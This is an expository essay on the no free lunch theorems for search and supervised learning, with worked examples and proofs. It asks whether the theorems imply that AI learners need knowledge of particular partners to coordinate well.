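# No Free Lunch Theorems and Learners That Adapt to Any Partner

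## The question and the terms it uses

The no free lunch (NFL) theorems are mathematical results about the limits of search and learning. The best-known ones show that any two methods have the same average performance over all possible problems. Others show that no single method succeeds on every problem that some method can solve. Both kinds reflect what *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), a paper on learning patterns in streams of binary data, calls the basic insight that "there can be no optimal general-purpose approach to learning".

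Some people apply this insight to learners that deal with other agents. They argue that if no method is best for every problem, a program designed to get along with anyone cannot do very well in a particular office, family or market unless it exploits knowledge of the people there. Whether the theorems support that conclusion depends on what they assume and what exactly the conclusion means. Most of the terms can be defined using a small game.

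### A game with two doors

Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with a left door and a right door, and cannot talk. They play ten rounds. In each round, both pick a door, and each earns one point if they pick the same side and nothing otherwise. Each then learns what the other picked. Now suppose a computer program replaces Alice. It has the rules of the game but no information about Bob.

The program is a *learner*: it adjusts its choices to what it has observed. Bob is its *partner*, meaning another agent, human or artificial, whose actions affect the learner's payoff. (Where the two have conflicting interests, the partner is an opponent.) A *payoff table* lists what each combination of choices earns, and in this game both players earn the same:

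| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner picks right** | 0 | 1 |

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses the same game with three or more options instead of two doors. It too assumes that the learner knows the whole payoff table, so the learner only has to discover the partner's behaviour.

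A *strategy* is a rule that fixes the next choice, or the probability of each choice, for every possible history of play. "Always left" is a strategy, and so is "pick whatever the other player picked last time". The *best response* to a strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. If Bob always picks left, the best response is to pick left every time, for ten points. If Bob copies the learner's previous door, the best response is to match his opening pick and then never move. A learner that also copies can do very badly against this second Bob, because if the two start on different doors, they swap doors every round and never meet. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from it which Bob it faces.

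Two joint solutions, "both always left" and "both always right", each earn the full ten points, but the players earn nothing if one always chooses left and the other always chooses right. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. Driving on the left or the right is a common example, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses to explain why a self-driving car has to know local custom as well as the road. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained independently may not arrive at compatible conventions. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents that practise only with copies of themselves usually settle on arbitrary conventions, so they score highly with those copies and fail with strangers.

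### Priors and biases

Bob could be following a great many strategies, even excluding those that involve chance. In a three-round game, Bob has nothing to react to before the first round. Before the second, the learner has made one of two choices, and before the third, one of four sequences of choices. Bob's strategy must specify a door for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible strategies. With ten rounds, there are 1,023 situations, and the number of strategies has 308 digits.

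A *prior over problems* is a probability distribution that gives the chance of each possible problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) writes it as P(*f*), the probability that *f* is the function whose lowest or highest value a search method is trying to find. In the door game, Bob's strategy is unknown, so the prior is over his possible strategies, and the choice of prior matters a great deal.

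Suppose first that all of Bob's strategies are equally likely. His choice of door in each situation is then a fair coin toss, independent of his earlier choices, so every learner averages half a point per round, or five points in ten rounds. Suppose instead that Bob always picks left or always picks right, with even odds. A learner that picks its first door at random and then copies Bob's last choice averages nine and a half points in ten rounds, while one that starts the same way but then avoids his last choice averages half a point.

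The copying learner does well in the second case because of its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. After Bob has picked left four times running, "Bob always picks left" and "Bob picks left four times and then right" fit the record equally well. The copier's design makes it act on the first. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), every algorithm that works from data alone must have some such bias, and the bias determines where the algorithm performs well or badly. The designer need not be aware of it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) observes that designers of search algorithms usually specify P(*f*) only implicitly, for instance by restricting attention to one class of problems.

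### What makes a learner general-purpose

A *general-purpose learner* is designed without using any information about the particular individual or group it will meet. It may learn a lot about Bob during the ten rounds, and it may build a *partner model*, an explicit or implicit representation that predicts how he will act. A designer who had watched Bob play before, or who knew that everyone in Bob's town goes left, would write a different program, one that starts with the left door and probably stays there.

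Researchers have long tried to build general-purpose learners of this kind. One example is S++, the main algorithm in *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014). It starts with a set of candidate strategies, rules some out by reasoning over several models of the opponent, and selects one of the rest at each step. The paper's standard is that such an algorithm should play effectively against arbitrary associates within a hundred rounds, because people will not play many more.

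Researchers who study cooperation have their own names for the task. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) defines *ad hoc teamwork* as training an agent to do well in a team of unknown agents. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Zhang and Liang (2026) attempt this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first train a population of agents, each playing with itself, across many computer-generated environments. They then train another agent to cooperate with members of that population, hoping it will also cooperate well with new people in new environments.

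That last example shows that the line between a general-purpose learner and a tailored one is not perfectly sharp. Zhang and Liang's agent gets no advance information about the person it will meet, but its training population reflects a guess about what partners are like, and that guess may suit some people better than others.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the inference from the theorems to the need for knowledge of particular partners runs as follows:

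1. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well.
2. Meeting an unknown partner is such a problem.
3. A learner with no knowledge of particular partners therefore has no grounds to expect better than average results.
4. So high performance in a specific setting requires exploiting knowledge of the individuals or groups in it.

The first step is the NFL theorem for search, or its counterpart for learning from examples, without the conditions included in the exact statements. The second step applies the result to people instead of functions and data sets by replacing the unknown *f* with Bob's strategy.

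The third step turns a fact about averages into a claim about what a designer may expect. Wolpert and Macready make this move for optimisation. They argue that a practitioner who knows something about the problem but leaves it out of the algorithm is working with an effectively uniform prior, and so has "no formal assurances that the algorithm chosen will be at all effective". Even if the problem has structure, someone must know that structure and build it into the choice of algorithm. In the door game, Bob's habit gives the designer no reason to choose the copying learner over its opposite unless the designer knows about it.

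The fourth step moves from what a designer may expect to what a learner can achieve, and includes a claim about what kind of knowledge would make up the shortfall. It can be read in two ways.

On the *strong reading*, a learner without knowledge of the individuals or groups it meets gains nothing. In the door game, it can do no better than someone who picks doors by tossing a coin and averages five points in ten. On the *weak reading*, such a learner may gain something, even a lot, but can't count on the best attainable result. If Bob's strategy involves no chance, that result is ten points, because a player who knew the strategy in advance would match him in every round. A learner that averaged eight points would refute the strong reading but not the weak one. The weak reading doesn't specify how large the shortfall is. It could be half a point or five, and the difference matters to anyone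 deciding whether to collect information about Bob.

Powers and Shoham, computer scientists at Stanford, proposed criteria for learning in repeated games that allow for both levels of success. Against opponents from a class the designer specifies, the learner's payoff should approach that of the best response. Against all other opponents, it need only approach the *security level*, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In the door game the security level is half a point per round, because a player who tosses a fair coin averages that much against any Bob. The criteria also require a nearly optimal payoff when the learner plays a copy of itself.

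### Who has drawn such conclusions

In optimisation, the conclusion is as old as the theorems. Wolpert and Macready close their 1997 paper by stressing the importance of building problem-specific knowledge into an algorithm's behaviour. They put it more strongly in a later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, where they write that the equal averages highlight "the need for exploiting problem-specific knowledge to achieve better than random performance". This is the strong reading, with problems in the place of partners, although the same paper also proves that the equality fails in one kind of game. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* stays closer to the third step, arguing that without an argument for a particular P(*f*), nobody has a formal justification for believing that a favourite algorithm performs well.

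The theorems have also entered the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence is a sensible goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites them against any definition of intelligence that covers every computable task. "Performance gains require assumptions about the problem class", it says, and it adds that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for each. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the paper's four authors, had already argued in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning, but held that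 brains are nonetheless extremely general. Both sides were talking about tasks, and neither claimed that a learner needs to know the particular people it works with. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to prize speed of adaptation.

Research on cooperation comes closer to the fourth step as stated. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in some repeated games no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every partner that adapts to it. They compare the learner with the strategy from a fixed set that would be the best choice for someone who knew how the partner plays, so their result falls under the weak reading. They do not derive it from the NFL theorems.

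*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes its name from these theorems but proves a different result. It concerns a person and a machine, or any set of agents, who each estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. All of them are *calibrated*, which means that events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. The paper proves that any rule for combining their estimates into one verdict, if it is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent, must essentially always defer to the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. Good information about each agent separately is therefore not enough, and "successful collaboration hinges on learning joint information across agents". This requires knowing how the judgements of these particular agents are related.

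Dafoe and colleagues reached a similar view from experience, without a theorem. They argue that machines are more likely to succeed with human partners if their design accounts for human habits of thought, cultural context and personal preferences. Their example is self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers who, for example, inch forward at intersections.

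In the abstract of a later talk on ad hoc teamwork, Oliehoek and Loftin conclude from their impossibility result that an algorithm can meet a standard of good teamwork only if that standard limits which partners it covers. They ask whether one "universal" class could include all reasonable strategies, or whether designers must supply background information about the partners their agents are likely to meet.

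## The theorem for optimisation

The first step of the argument rests on a theorem about searching for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function. When Wolpert and Macready published it in 1997, interest had been growing for decades in search methods that require little information about the problem. Many of these methods imitate natural processes. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones from the better ones, while simulated annealing is modelled on how materials cool. Wolpert and Macready wanted to know how the performance of such a method depends on the problem it is used to solve.

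### The set-up

Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a machine and can judge a setting only by trying it. The possible settings form the *search space* X, which has *n* points. The possible results form a set Y of *k* values. Both sets are finite, as they always are on a digital computer. The unknown function *f* gives each point in X a value from Y, and F is the set of all such functions. Each of the *n* points can take any of *k* values, so F contains *k*ⁿ functions. With ten settings and ten possible results, F contains ten billion functions.

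A *sample* of size *m* lists the *m* different points tried so far, in order, with their values. An *algorithm* is a rule that takes only a sample, which may be empty, and returns a point not in it. Its performance after *m* steps can be measured by any quantity that depends only on the values found, such as the highest value.

### The theorem and its proof

Let *y* stand for a sequence of values *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, and let P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that algorithm *a* finds exactly that sequence in its first *m* steps on *f*. If the algorithm involves no chance, this probability is either 0 or 1. Theorem 1 states that for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m* and any *y*,

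Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every *f* in F. For algorithms without chance, this is a statement about counting, as Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, point out: any given sequence of values turns up on the same number of functions whichever algorithm does the searching. Performance depends only on the values, so any given level of performance also turns up equally often, and the averages must agree.

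The proof consists of finding that number. It is *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ, and induction on the number of samples shows why.

1. *One sample.* The algorithm has nothing to react to, so its first point is the same for every function. Fixing the value there at *y*₁ leaves *n* − 1 points free to take any of *k* values, which makes *k*ⁿ⁻¹ functions.
2. *One more sample.* Suppose that exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ. On all of them the algorithm has tried the same points, because at each step it had the same sample in front of it. These functions therefore agree on the *m* points tried and include every possible combination of values on the rest. The algorithm now picks a new point, again the same one for all of them. Exactly one in *k* of these functions has the value *y*ₘ₊₁ there, which leaves *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹.

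The algorithm determines which functions produce a given sequence, but not how many. Wolpert and Macready's proof makes the same argument with sums of probabilities. The intuition, they write, is to ensure that an algorithm's past performance "has no bearing on its future performance". The result extends to algorithms that choose their next point partly at random, provided they never revisit a point, because running such an algorithm is equivalent to picking a deterministic one at random, and these all have the same average performance.

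### Eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, and two possible values, 0 and 1, where 1 is better. This gives 2³ = 8 functions. Each method may try two points. One *fixed* method tries A and then B, whatever the value at A. One *adaptive* method tries C first, then B if the value at C is 1 or A if it is 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed method finds | Best | Adaptive method finds | Best |
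|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both columns of findings, each of the four possible pairs appears exactly twice. Only the pair 0, 0 has no 1, so both methods find a 1 on six of the eight functions, and their expected best value is 3/4. The adaptive method does better on the second function and worse on the third. There are twelve deterministic methods (three starting points, two possible next points after a 0 and two after a 1), and each averages 3/4.

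Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested the next larger case, all sixteen functions on four points, with all 24 fixed orders of visiting the points. The results were consistent with the theorem. Sroka then built new test sets from sums and differences of the same functions, and some orders did reliably better than others on those sets.

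Under the theorem, all methods have the same average performance, but that performance can still be good. Suppose a function takes whole-number values from 1 to 100, and a method looks for a low value by trying twenty different points. Averaged over all functions, each new value is equally likely to be any of the hundred, so the chance that all twenty exceed 10 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Every method therefore finds a value of 10 or lower on about 88 per cent of functions. Wolpert and Macready propose figures of this kind as a benchmark, since there is little reason to think an algorithm suits a given problem if it doesn't beat them.

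The tie also makes some calculations easy, because the answer for the simplest algorithm applies to all the others. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a formula for the average time to find a good enough point. If *g* of the *n* points are good enough and every placement of them is equally likely, any algorithm that never repeats a point needs (*n* + 1)/(*g* + 1) tries on average. With nine good points among a thousand, that is about a hundred tries.

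### Why climbing and descending tie

The theorem's most surprising result is that *hill climbing* and *hill descending* are equally good at finding high values when averaged over all functions. Hill climbing examines the neighbours of its current point, moves to the highest and repeats, while hill descending does the same but moves to the lowest.

Imagine points in a row with whole-number values from 0 to 9. A search has found a 3 at the fourth point and a 5 at the fifth. The values seem to be rising to the right, so a climber tries the sixth point, while a descender tries the third. Among all the functions with those two values, a tenth have a 9 at the sixth point, a tenth have an 8, and so on down to 0. The same is true of the third point, so the expected value is 4.5 for both methods. Climbing helps only when high points tend to have high neighbours, and in the full set F each function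 with that tendency has counterparts without it.

According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the descender beats the climber on "as many" functions as it loses on, if each win is weighted by its size. A fair comparison must also count every neighbour a method examines, not just the one it moves to. Otherwise, when a climber has many neighbours to check, most of the information it gathers would go uncounted.

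### What the comparison leaves out

Many practical algorithms keep no record of the points they have tried and so try the same point repeatedly. Wolpert and Macready still include these algorithms in the comparison, but count only distinct points towards each algorithm's *m* steps.

If algorithms could repeat points, they would no longer all perform equally on average. In the eight-function case, a method that spends both its tries on A has an expected best value of only 1/2. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, prove a general version. If finding more values can never lower the score, a randomly chosen algorithm that avoids repeats does at least as well on average as a randomly chosen one that allows them. This holds for any set of problems and any prior over them. Because the result compares randomly chosen algorithms, a particular algorithm that repeats points could still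 do very well on problems that suit it. The result also doesn't help in choosing among algorithms that never repeat points. The advantage comes only from avoiding wasted tries, which requires no knowledge of *f*.

The theorem doesn't account for running time either, so an algorithm that needs an hour to choose each point ties with one that needs a millisecond. It also doesn't cover methods that get information in ways other than trying complete solutions. Wolpert and Macready give the example of *branch and bound*, which evaluates partial solutions. When a delivery round is being planned, the first three stops may already take longer than the best complete round found so far. The algorithm can then discard every round that begins with those stops without measuring any of them.

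The theorem's restriction to finite sets also matters. Alabert and colleagues study random functions on an interval of the real line and show that, under mild technical conditions, all search algorithms perform equally well on average only if the function is essentially constant, in which case there is nothing to search for.

### Performance as fit

The theorem weights all functions equally. To drop that assumption, Wolpert and Macready bring in the prior P(*f*). The probability that algorithm *a* finds the values *y* is then

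P(*y* | *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) P(*f*),

again summing over every *f* in F. This is an *inner product*: take two lists of numbers, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The first list describes how the algorithm behaves on each function and contains nothing about the world. The second gives the chance of meeting each function and contains nothing about the algorithm. Expected performance has the same form, with the algorithm's score on each function as the first list.

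The two "Best" columns in the table are lists of this kind, each with six 1s and two 0s. With a uniform prior, every entry has weight 1/8, and both methods score 3/4. Now suppose the values never fall from A to B to C, and that the four functions with this property (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1) are equally likely. The fixed method succeeds on two and scores 1/2. The adaptive method succeeds on three and scores 3/4, the highest possible score, because the first function has no 1 to find. On the other four functions, the fixed method succeeds every time and the adaptive method succeeds three times, so the adaptive method's loss on this group equals its gain on the first.

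Wolpert and Macready also describe this geometrically, treating each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. For a given *y*, the arrows of all deterministic algorithms have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform prior, so they lie on a cone around it. Any other prior is an arrow pointing in a different direction from the diagonal, and the best algorithm for that prior is the one whose arrow lies closest to the prior's.

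Wolpert and Macready use this picture to explain why many algorithms work well in practice. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In their view, years of research have fitted the algorithms for this problem to the cases that researchers care about, even though nobody has written down the corresponding P(*f*). Each algorithm fits a class of problems and needs no advance information about the particular cities.

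The formula has no term for what the designer knows. An algorithm that fits the prior by luck performs just as well as one fitted on purpose. Wolpert and Macready accept this, writing that without built-in knowledge, success relies on "a fortuitous matching". This leaves a gap in the third and fourth steps of the argument, because a designer who has no grounds to expect good results may still get them.

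### Problems that change over time

Theorem 2 covers functions that change during the search. The first sample uses an initial function *f*₁. Before each later sample, a transformation T turns the current function into another one. T must be one-to-one, so that no two functions turn into the same function. Otherwise T could turn many functions into a few that suit certain algorithms.

There are two natural ways to score such a search. A fishing boat cares how many fish were at each spot when it got there, while an investor who buys several plots of land cares what they are all worth at the end. Theorem 2 applies to both. For any initial function and any two algorithms,

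Σ P(*y* | *f*₁, T, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*₁, T, *m*, *b*),

where the sums now run over all the ways the function could change. The sequence *y* has to leave out the first value, because *f*₁ is given and some algorithms will start at a better point of it than others.

The tie arises because, for every function in F, the same number of one-to-one transformations turn the current function into it. Averaged over all these transformations, the next function is equally likely to be any function in F, so earlier values don't help guide the search.

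If the way the function changes is known, algorithms can differ even when nothing is known about the initial function. Wolpert and Macready imagine a function whose values all shift one place along a row at each step. An algorithm that moves along the row at the same speed finds the same value every time, while other algorithms do not. The distribution of value sequences therefore depends on the algorithm, even when averaged over every initial function.

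In Theorem 2, the searcher's actions do not affect how the function changes. Wolpert and Macready did not deal with several interacting players until their 2005 paper *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*.

### Differences that the average hides

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ when compared one function at a time. One might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction* and construct an example with three points, A, B and C, and the values 1, 2 and 3.

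The first method starts at A. It goes to B if it finds a 1 or a 2, and to C if it finds a 3. The second starts at B and goes to A after a 1 and to C after a 2. Their proof doesn't depend on what the second method does after a 3, so we can suppose it goes to A. Finding a 2 and a 3 scores two points, finding a 1 and a 2 scores nothing, and any other pair scores one.

Both methods average exactly one point over the 27 functions. They tie on 18 of them. The first method wins on five, each time by one point. The second wins on four, three times by one point and once by two. The second method therefore never loses by more than one point, so someone who mainly wanted to avoid larger losses would have a reason to prefer it without knowing anything about *f*.

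It is unclear how much this matters, because the scoring rule is artificial and Wolpert and Macready did not know how common such asymmetries are. They proved that none can arise when the two algorithms never try any of the same points. More than twenty years later, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* still lists the subject as open, and speculates that the asymmetries might one day justify some widely used rules of thumb.

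### What the authors conclude for practice

Wolpert and Macready first warn about test results. Researchers often promote a new algorithm by showing that it beats its rivals on a few sample problems. Wolpert and Macready call such comparisons "of limited utility" because an algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, joke that anyone who claims a better algorithm on the basis of tests is "actually proving it's worse". The algorithm does do worse on average over all the remaining problems, but that average gives each problem the same weight, and Wolpert and Macready themselves say that no practitioner faces such an even mix.

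They point out that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if the designer knows what the structure is. This follows from symmetry. Averaging over all possible priors gives every function the same weight again, so all algorithms tie again for a designer who doesn't know which functions the prior favours. In the three-point example, knowing only that the values follow some pattern would not help.

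Wolpert and Macready also analyse a common way of choosing between algorithms, which is to run two of them on the same function for a while and then continue with the one that has found the better value. They prove that this does no better than continuing with the worse one, averaged over all the pairs of algorithms that could have produced those two samples. Here the function is held fixed and the algorithms vary, so justifying the procedure requires an assumption about how the algorithms relate to each other and to the function, not only one about P(*f*).

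Ideally, a designer would build in knowledge of the problem by writing down P(*f*) and deriving the algorithm that fits it best. Wolpert and Macready admitted that both steps are often difficult. They found it hard to describe P(*f*) even for round trips through a given number of cities. They were more hopeful about Markov random fields, statistical models in which the value at each point depends on the values at neighbouring points, because these specify P(*f*) directly.

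## The theorem for learning from examples

A search method chooses which points to try, whereas in *supervised learning* the learner gets a fixed set of cases with their correct labels, such as past patients and their diagnoses, and must label new cases. The NFL results for this task are slightly older than those for search. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner that performs well in some situations must perform equally poorly in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the same in a more general setting, extending work he began publishing in 1992.

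### Three days of porridge

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats porridge every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only how it tasted on earlier days. Three days allow 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner needs a prediction for each of the seven possible records of earlier days, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners, just as Bob had 128 strategies in a three-round game.

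The table compares two of the 128 learners. Both predict T on the first day. After that, the repeater predicts whatever happened the day before, and the switcher predicts the opposite. A learner's error is the share of its three predictions that are wrong.

| History | Repeater's error | Switcher's error |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 0 | 2/3 |
| T, T, N | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| T, N, T | 2/3 | 0 |
| T, N, N | 1/3 | 1/3 |
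| N, T, T | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| N, T, N | 1 | 1/3 |
| N, N, T | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| N, N, N | 1/3 | 1 |

Each learner has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The other 126 learners have the same distribution of errors, though in different histories. This is because, for any learner, each pattern of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history. If the pattern is hit, miss, hit, the learner's first prediction and the first hit together determine what happened on day one. That determines the learner's second prediction, and the miss then determines what happened on day two, and so on. Of the eight patterns, one has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

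If all eight histories are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of 1/2. This is also true of learners that give probabilities instead of firm predictions, provided that a learner that gives T a probability of 0.7 scores an error of 0.3 when the porridge is tasty and 0.7 when it isn't. A cautious learner has a very low or very high error in fewer histories, but its average error is the same.

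### Cases the learner has not seen

Wolpert and Schaffer worked with *classification*, in which the learner labels cases by their features. Suppose a bowl of porridge is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner sees six kinds with their labels and has to label the other two. Four of the 256 labellings agree with the six labels it has seen. Whatever the learner answers, it gets both remaining bowls right under one of these four, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so its average error on the two bowls across the four labellings is 1/2.

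*Off-training-set error* is error measured only on cases that the learner has not already seen. Write the labels as 0 and 1, and let π(*x*) be the probability of meeting case *x*, *f*(*x*) its true label and *h*(*x*) the learner's answer. Off-training-set error is then

Σ π(*x*) |*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ÷ Σ π(*x*),

where both sums run over the unseen cases. Learning theorists more often use *risk*, the probability of mislabelling a new case that may or may not be one of those in the training set. To get the risk, sum π(*x*) |*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| over all cases, seen and unseen.

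The theorem states that every learner's expected off-training-set error, averaged over all labellings, is exactly 1/2. It holds for any training set that leaves some cases out and any distribution π over the cases, however uneven. Only the labels need to be uniformly distributed. For any unseen case, the proof pairs each labelling with the one that differs from it on that case alone. Both produce the same training set, so the learner gives the same answer for that case under both labellings, and the answer is right under only one of them.

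The pairing works only if the choice of training cases doesn't depend on the labels of the cases left out. A shopkeeper who let customers sample only the tasty bowls would break this condition, because a customer could infer that the other bowls were bad.

Wolpert showed that the tie holds when every mistake counts equally, but not for some other measures, such as squared error. If a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, answering 1/2 always gives a squared error of 1/4, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average of 1/2. Answering 1/2 therefore gives a lower average error without any knowledge of *f*, but this gain doesn't come from learning, since a learner can ignore the data and still get it.

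Memory also gives a learner an advantage under ordinary risk. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, a learner that remembers the six it has seen has an average risk of 1/8, compared with 1/2 for a learner that ignores the data. Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, argued that this makes the theorem irrelevant to most machine learning. If the test distribution is fixed in advance, the theorem's conditions hold only when training and test cases can never coincide. Baxter compared this to teaching a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters.

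Baxter is right that any possible overlap breaks the exact tie, but in a large problem the learners remain very nearly tied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for cases with *m* yes-or-no features, where all combinations are equally likely. After *n* examples, the expected values of the two measures differ by at most *n*/2ᵐ. With 40 features and fewer than a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million, so every learner's ordinary risk, averaged over all labellings, is within a millionth of 1/2. Baxter's objection matters much only when a learner can expect to meet the same cases again, as with the eight bowls.

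### Cross-validation and its opposite

Cross-validation is a common way of choosing among learning methods. A researcher trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. *Anti-cross-validation* does the same but keeps the candidate with the most errors. Wolpert claims that the theorem gives the two methods equal standing. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* presents the reasoning through two scientists, A and B.

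1. Both scientists start with the same fixed list of candidate methods and receive the same training set.
2. A finds the candidate with the lowest cross-validation error, trains it on all the data and uses it to label new cases. B does the same with the candidate that has the highest error.
3. Because the list is fixed, A's whole procedure is a rule that turns any training set into labels for unseen cases. It is therefore a learning algorithm, and so is B's.
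4. The theorem covers every pair of learning algorithms. A and B therefore have the same average off-training-set error, and B's wins over A balance its losses, as with hill descending and hill climbing.

The porridge example shows this on a small scale. Suppose the list has only two candidates, "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", and five of the six bowls seen so far were tasty. A chooses the first candidate and B the second. If both remaining bowls are tasty, A makes no mistakes and B makes two. If neither is, the reverse happens, and if only one is, they tie. The five tasty bowls would favour A only if they made the remaining bowls more likely to be tasty, and under a uniform distribution they don't.

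Wolpert extends the point to people's track records. Even if Professor Smith has usually produced better search algorithms than Professor Jones, the ranking now reverses in as many possible worlds as it continues in.

Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation to cross-validation, which he describes as a formal version of the scientific method, in which theories compete to predict data gathered after they were proposed. But this preference for cross-validation must correspond to some prior over problems, and nobody has managed to write that prior down. Scientists argue about whether to favour smooth functions or simple hypotheses, but hardly anyone disputes that a test on fresh data can be trusted. Competitions with hidden test sets depend on that trust.

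### The worst case

A different form of the theorem does not average over problems, so it needs no assumption about how likely each problem is. It appears in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Hirata (2025) formalised it for the proof-checking program Isabelle in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

Suppose a learner receives *m* labelled examples, where *m* is less than half the number of possible cases. Then, for any such learner, there is a distribution of labelled cases on which some classifier makes no mistakes, but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of producing a classifier with a risk of 1/8 or more. The proof uses the same pairing as before.

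1. *Choose the cases.* Take 2*m* cases and make them equally likely. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label them.
2. *Count the unseen.* The learner sees at most *m* of these cases, so at least half remain unseen.
3. *Pair the labellings.* Averaged over all the labellings, the learner is wrong about each unseen case half the time. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. *Pick the worst.* An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so under at least one labelling the learner's expected risk is 1/4 or more.
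5. *Turn the expectation into a probability.* Let *p* be the chance of a risk of at least 1/8 under that labelling. The expected risk is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. For this to reach 1/4, *p* must be at least 1/7.

The proof uses the uniform average in step 3 only to show that a bad labelling exists. The result gets stronger as the number of possible cases grows. If there are more than ten times as many possible cases as examples, some labelling gives the learner an expected risk of at least 45 per cent.

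Another learner succeeds on the distribution that defeats this one. The trivial example ignores its data and always outputs the correct labelling. A less trivial learner does nearly as well if it has a list of candidate labellings that includes the correct one. Suppose the list has a thousand candidates and the learner picks any that fits its examples. A candidate with a risk of 1/8 or more fits 70 random examples with a probability of at most (7/8)⁷⁰, or about 0.00009, so the chance that any such candidate on the list fits them all is less than 9 per cent.

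Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this kind of result as the valid core of the NFL theorems: every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. This rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't show that all learners are equally good or that the bad situations are common.

### Better learners but no best one

Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* also avoids any prior over problems. It concerns learners that try to predict each bit in an endless stream of 0s and 1s from the bits before it. By one of Belot's standards, a learner succeeds on a stream if it eventually stops making mistakes.

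Every learner meets this standard on infinitely many streams but fails on far more. Any finite string of bits can be extended into an infinite stream by repeatedly adding the learner's prediction of the next bit. The learner meets the standard only on streams formed this way. There are no more of these than there are finite strings, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas the set of all infinite streams is too large to number.

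Each learner also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite prediction. The two can't both succeed on the same stream, because once one stops making mistakes, every prediction the other makes is wrong.

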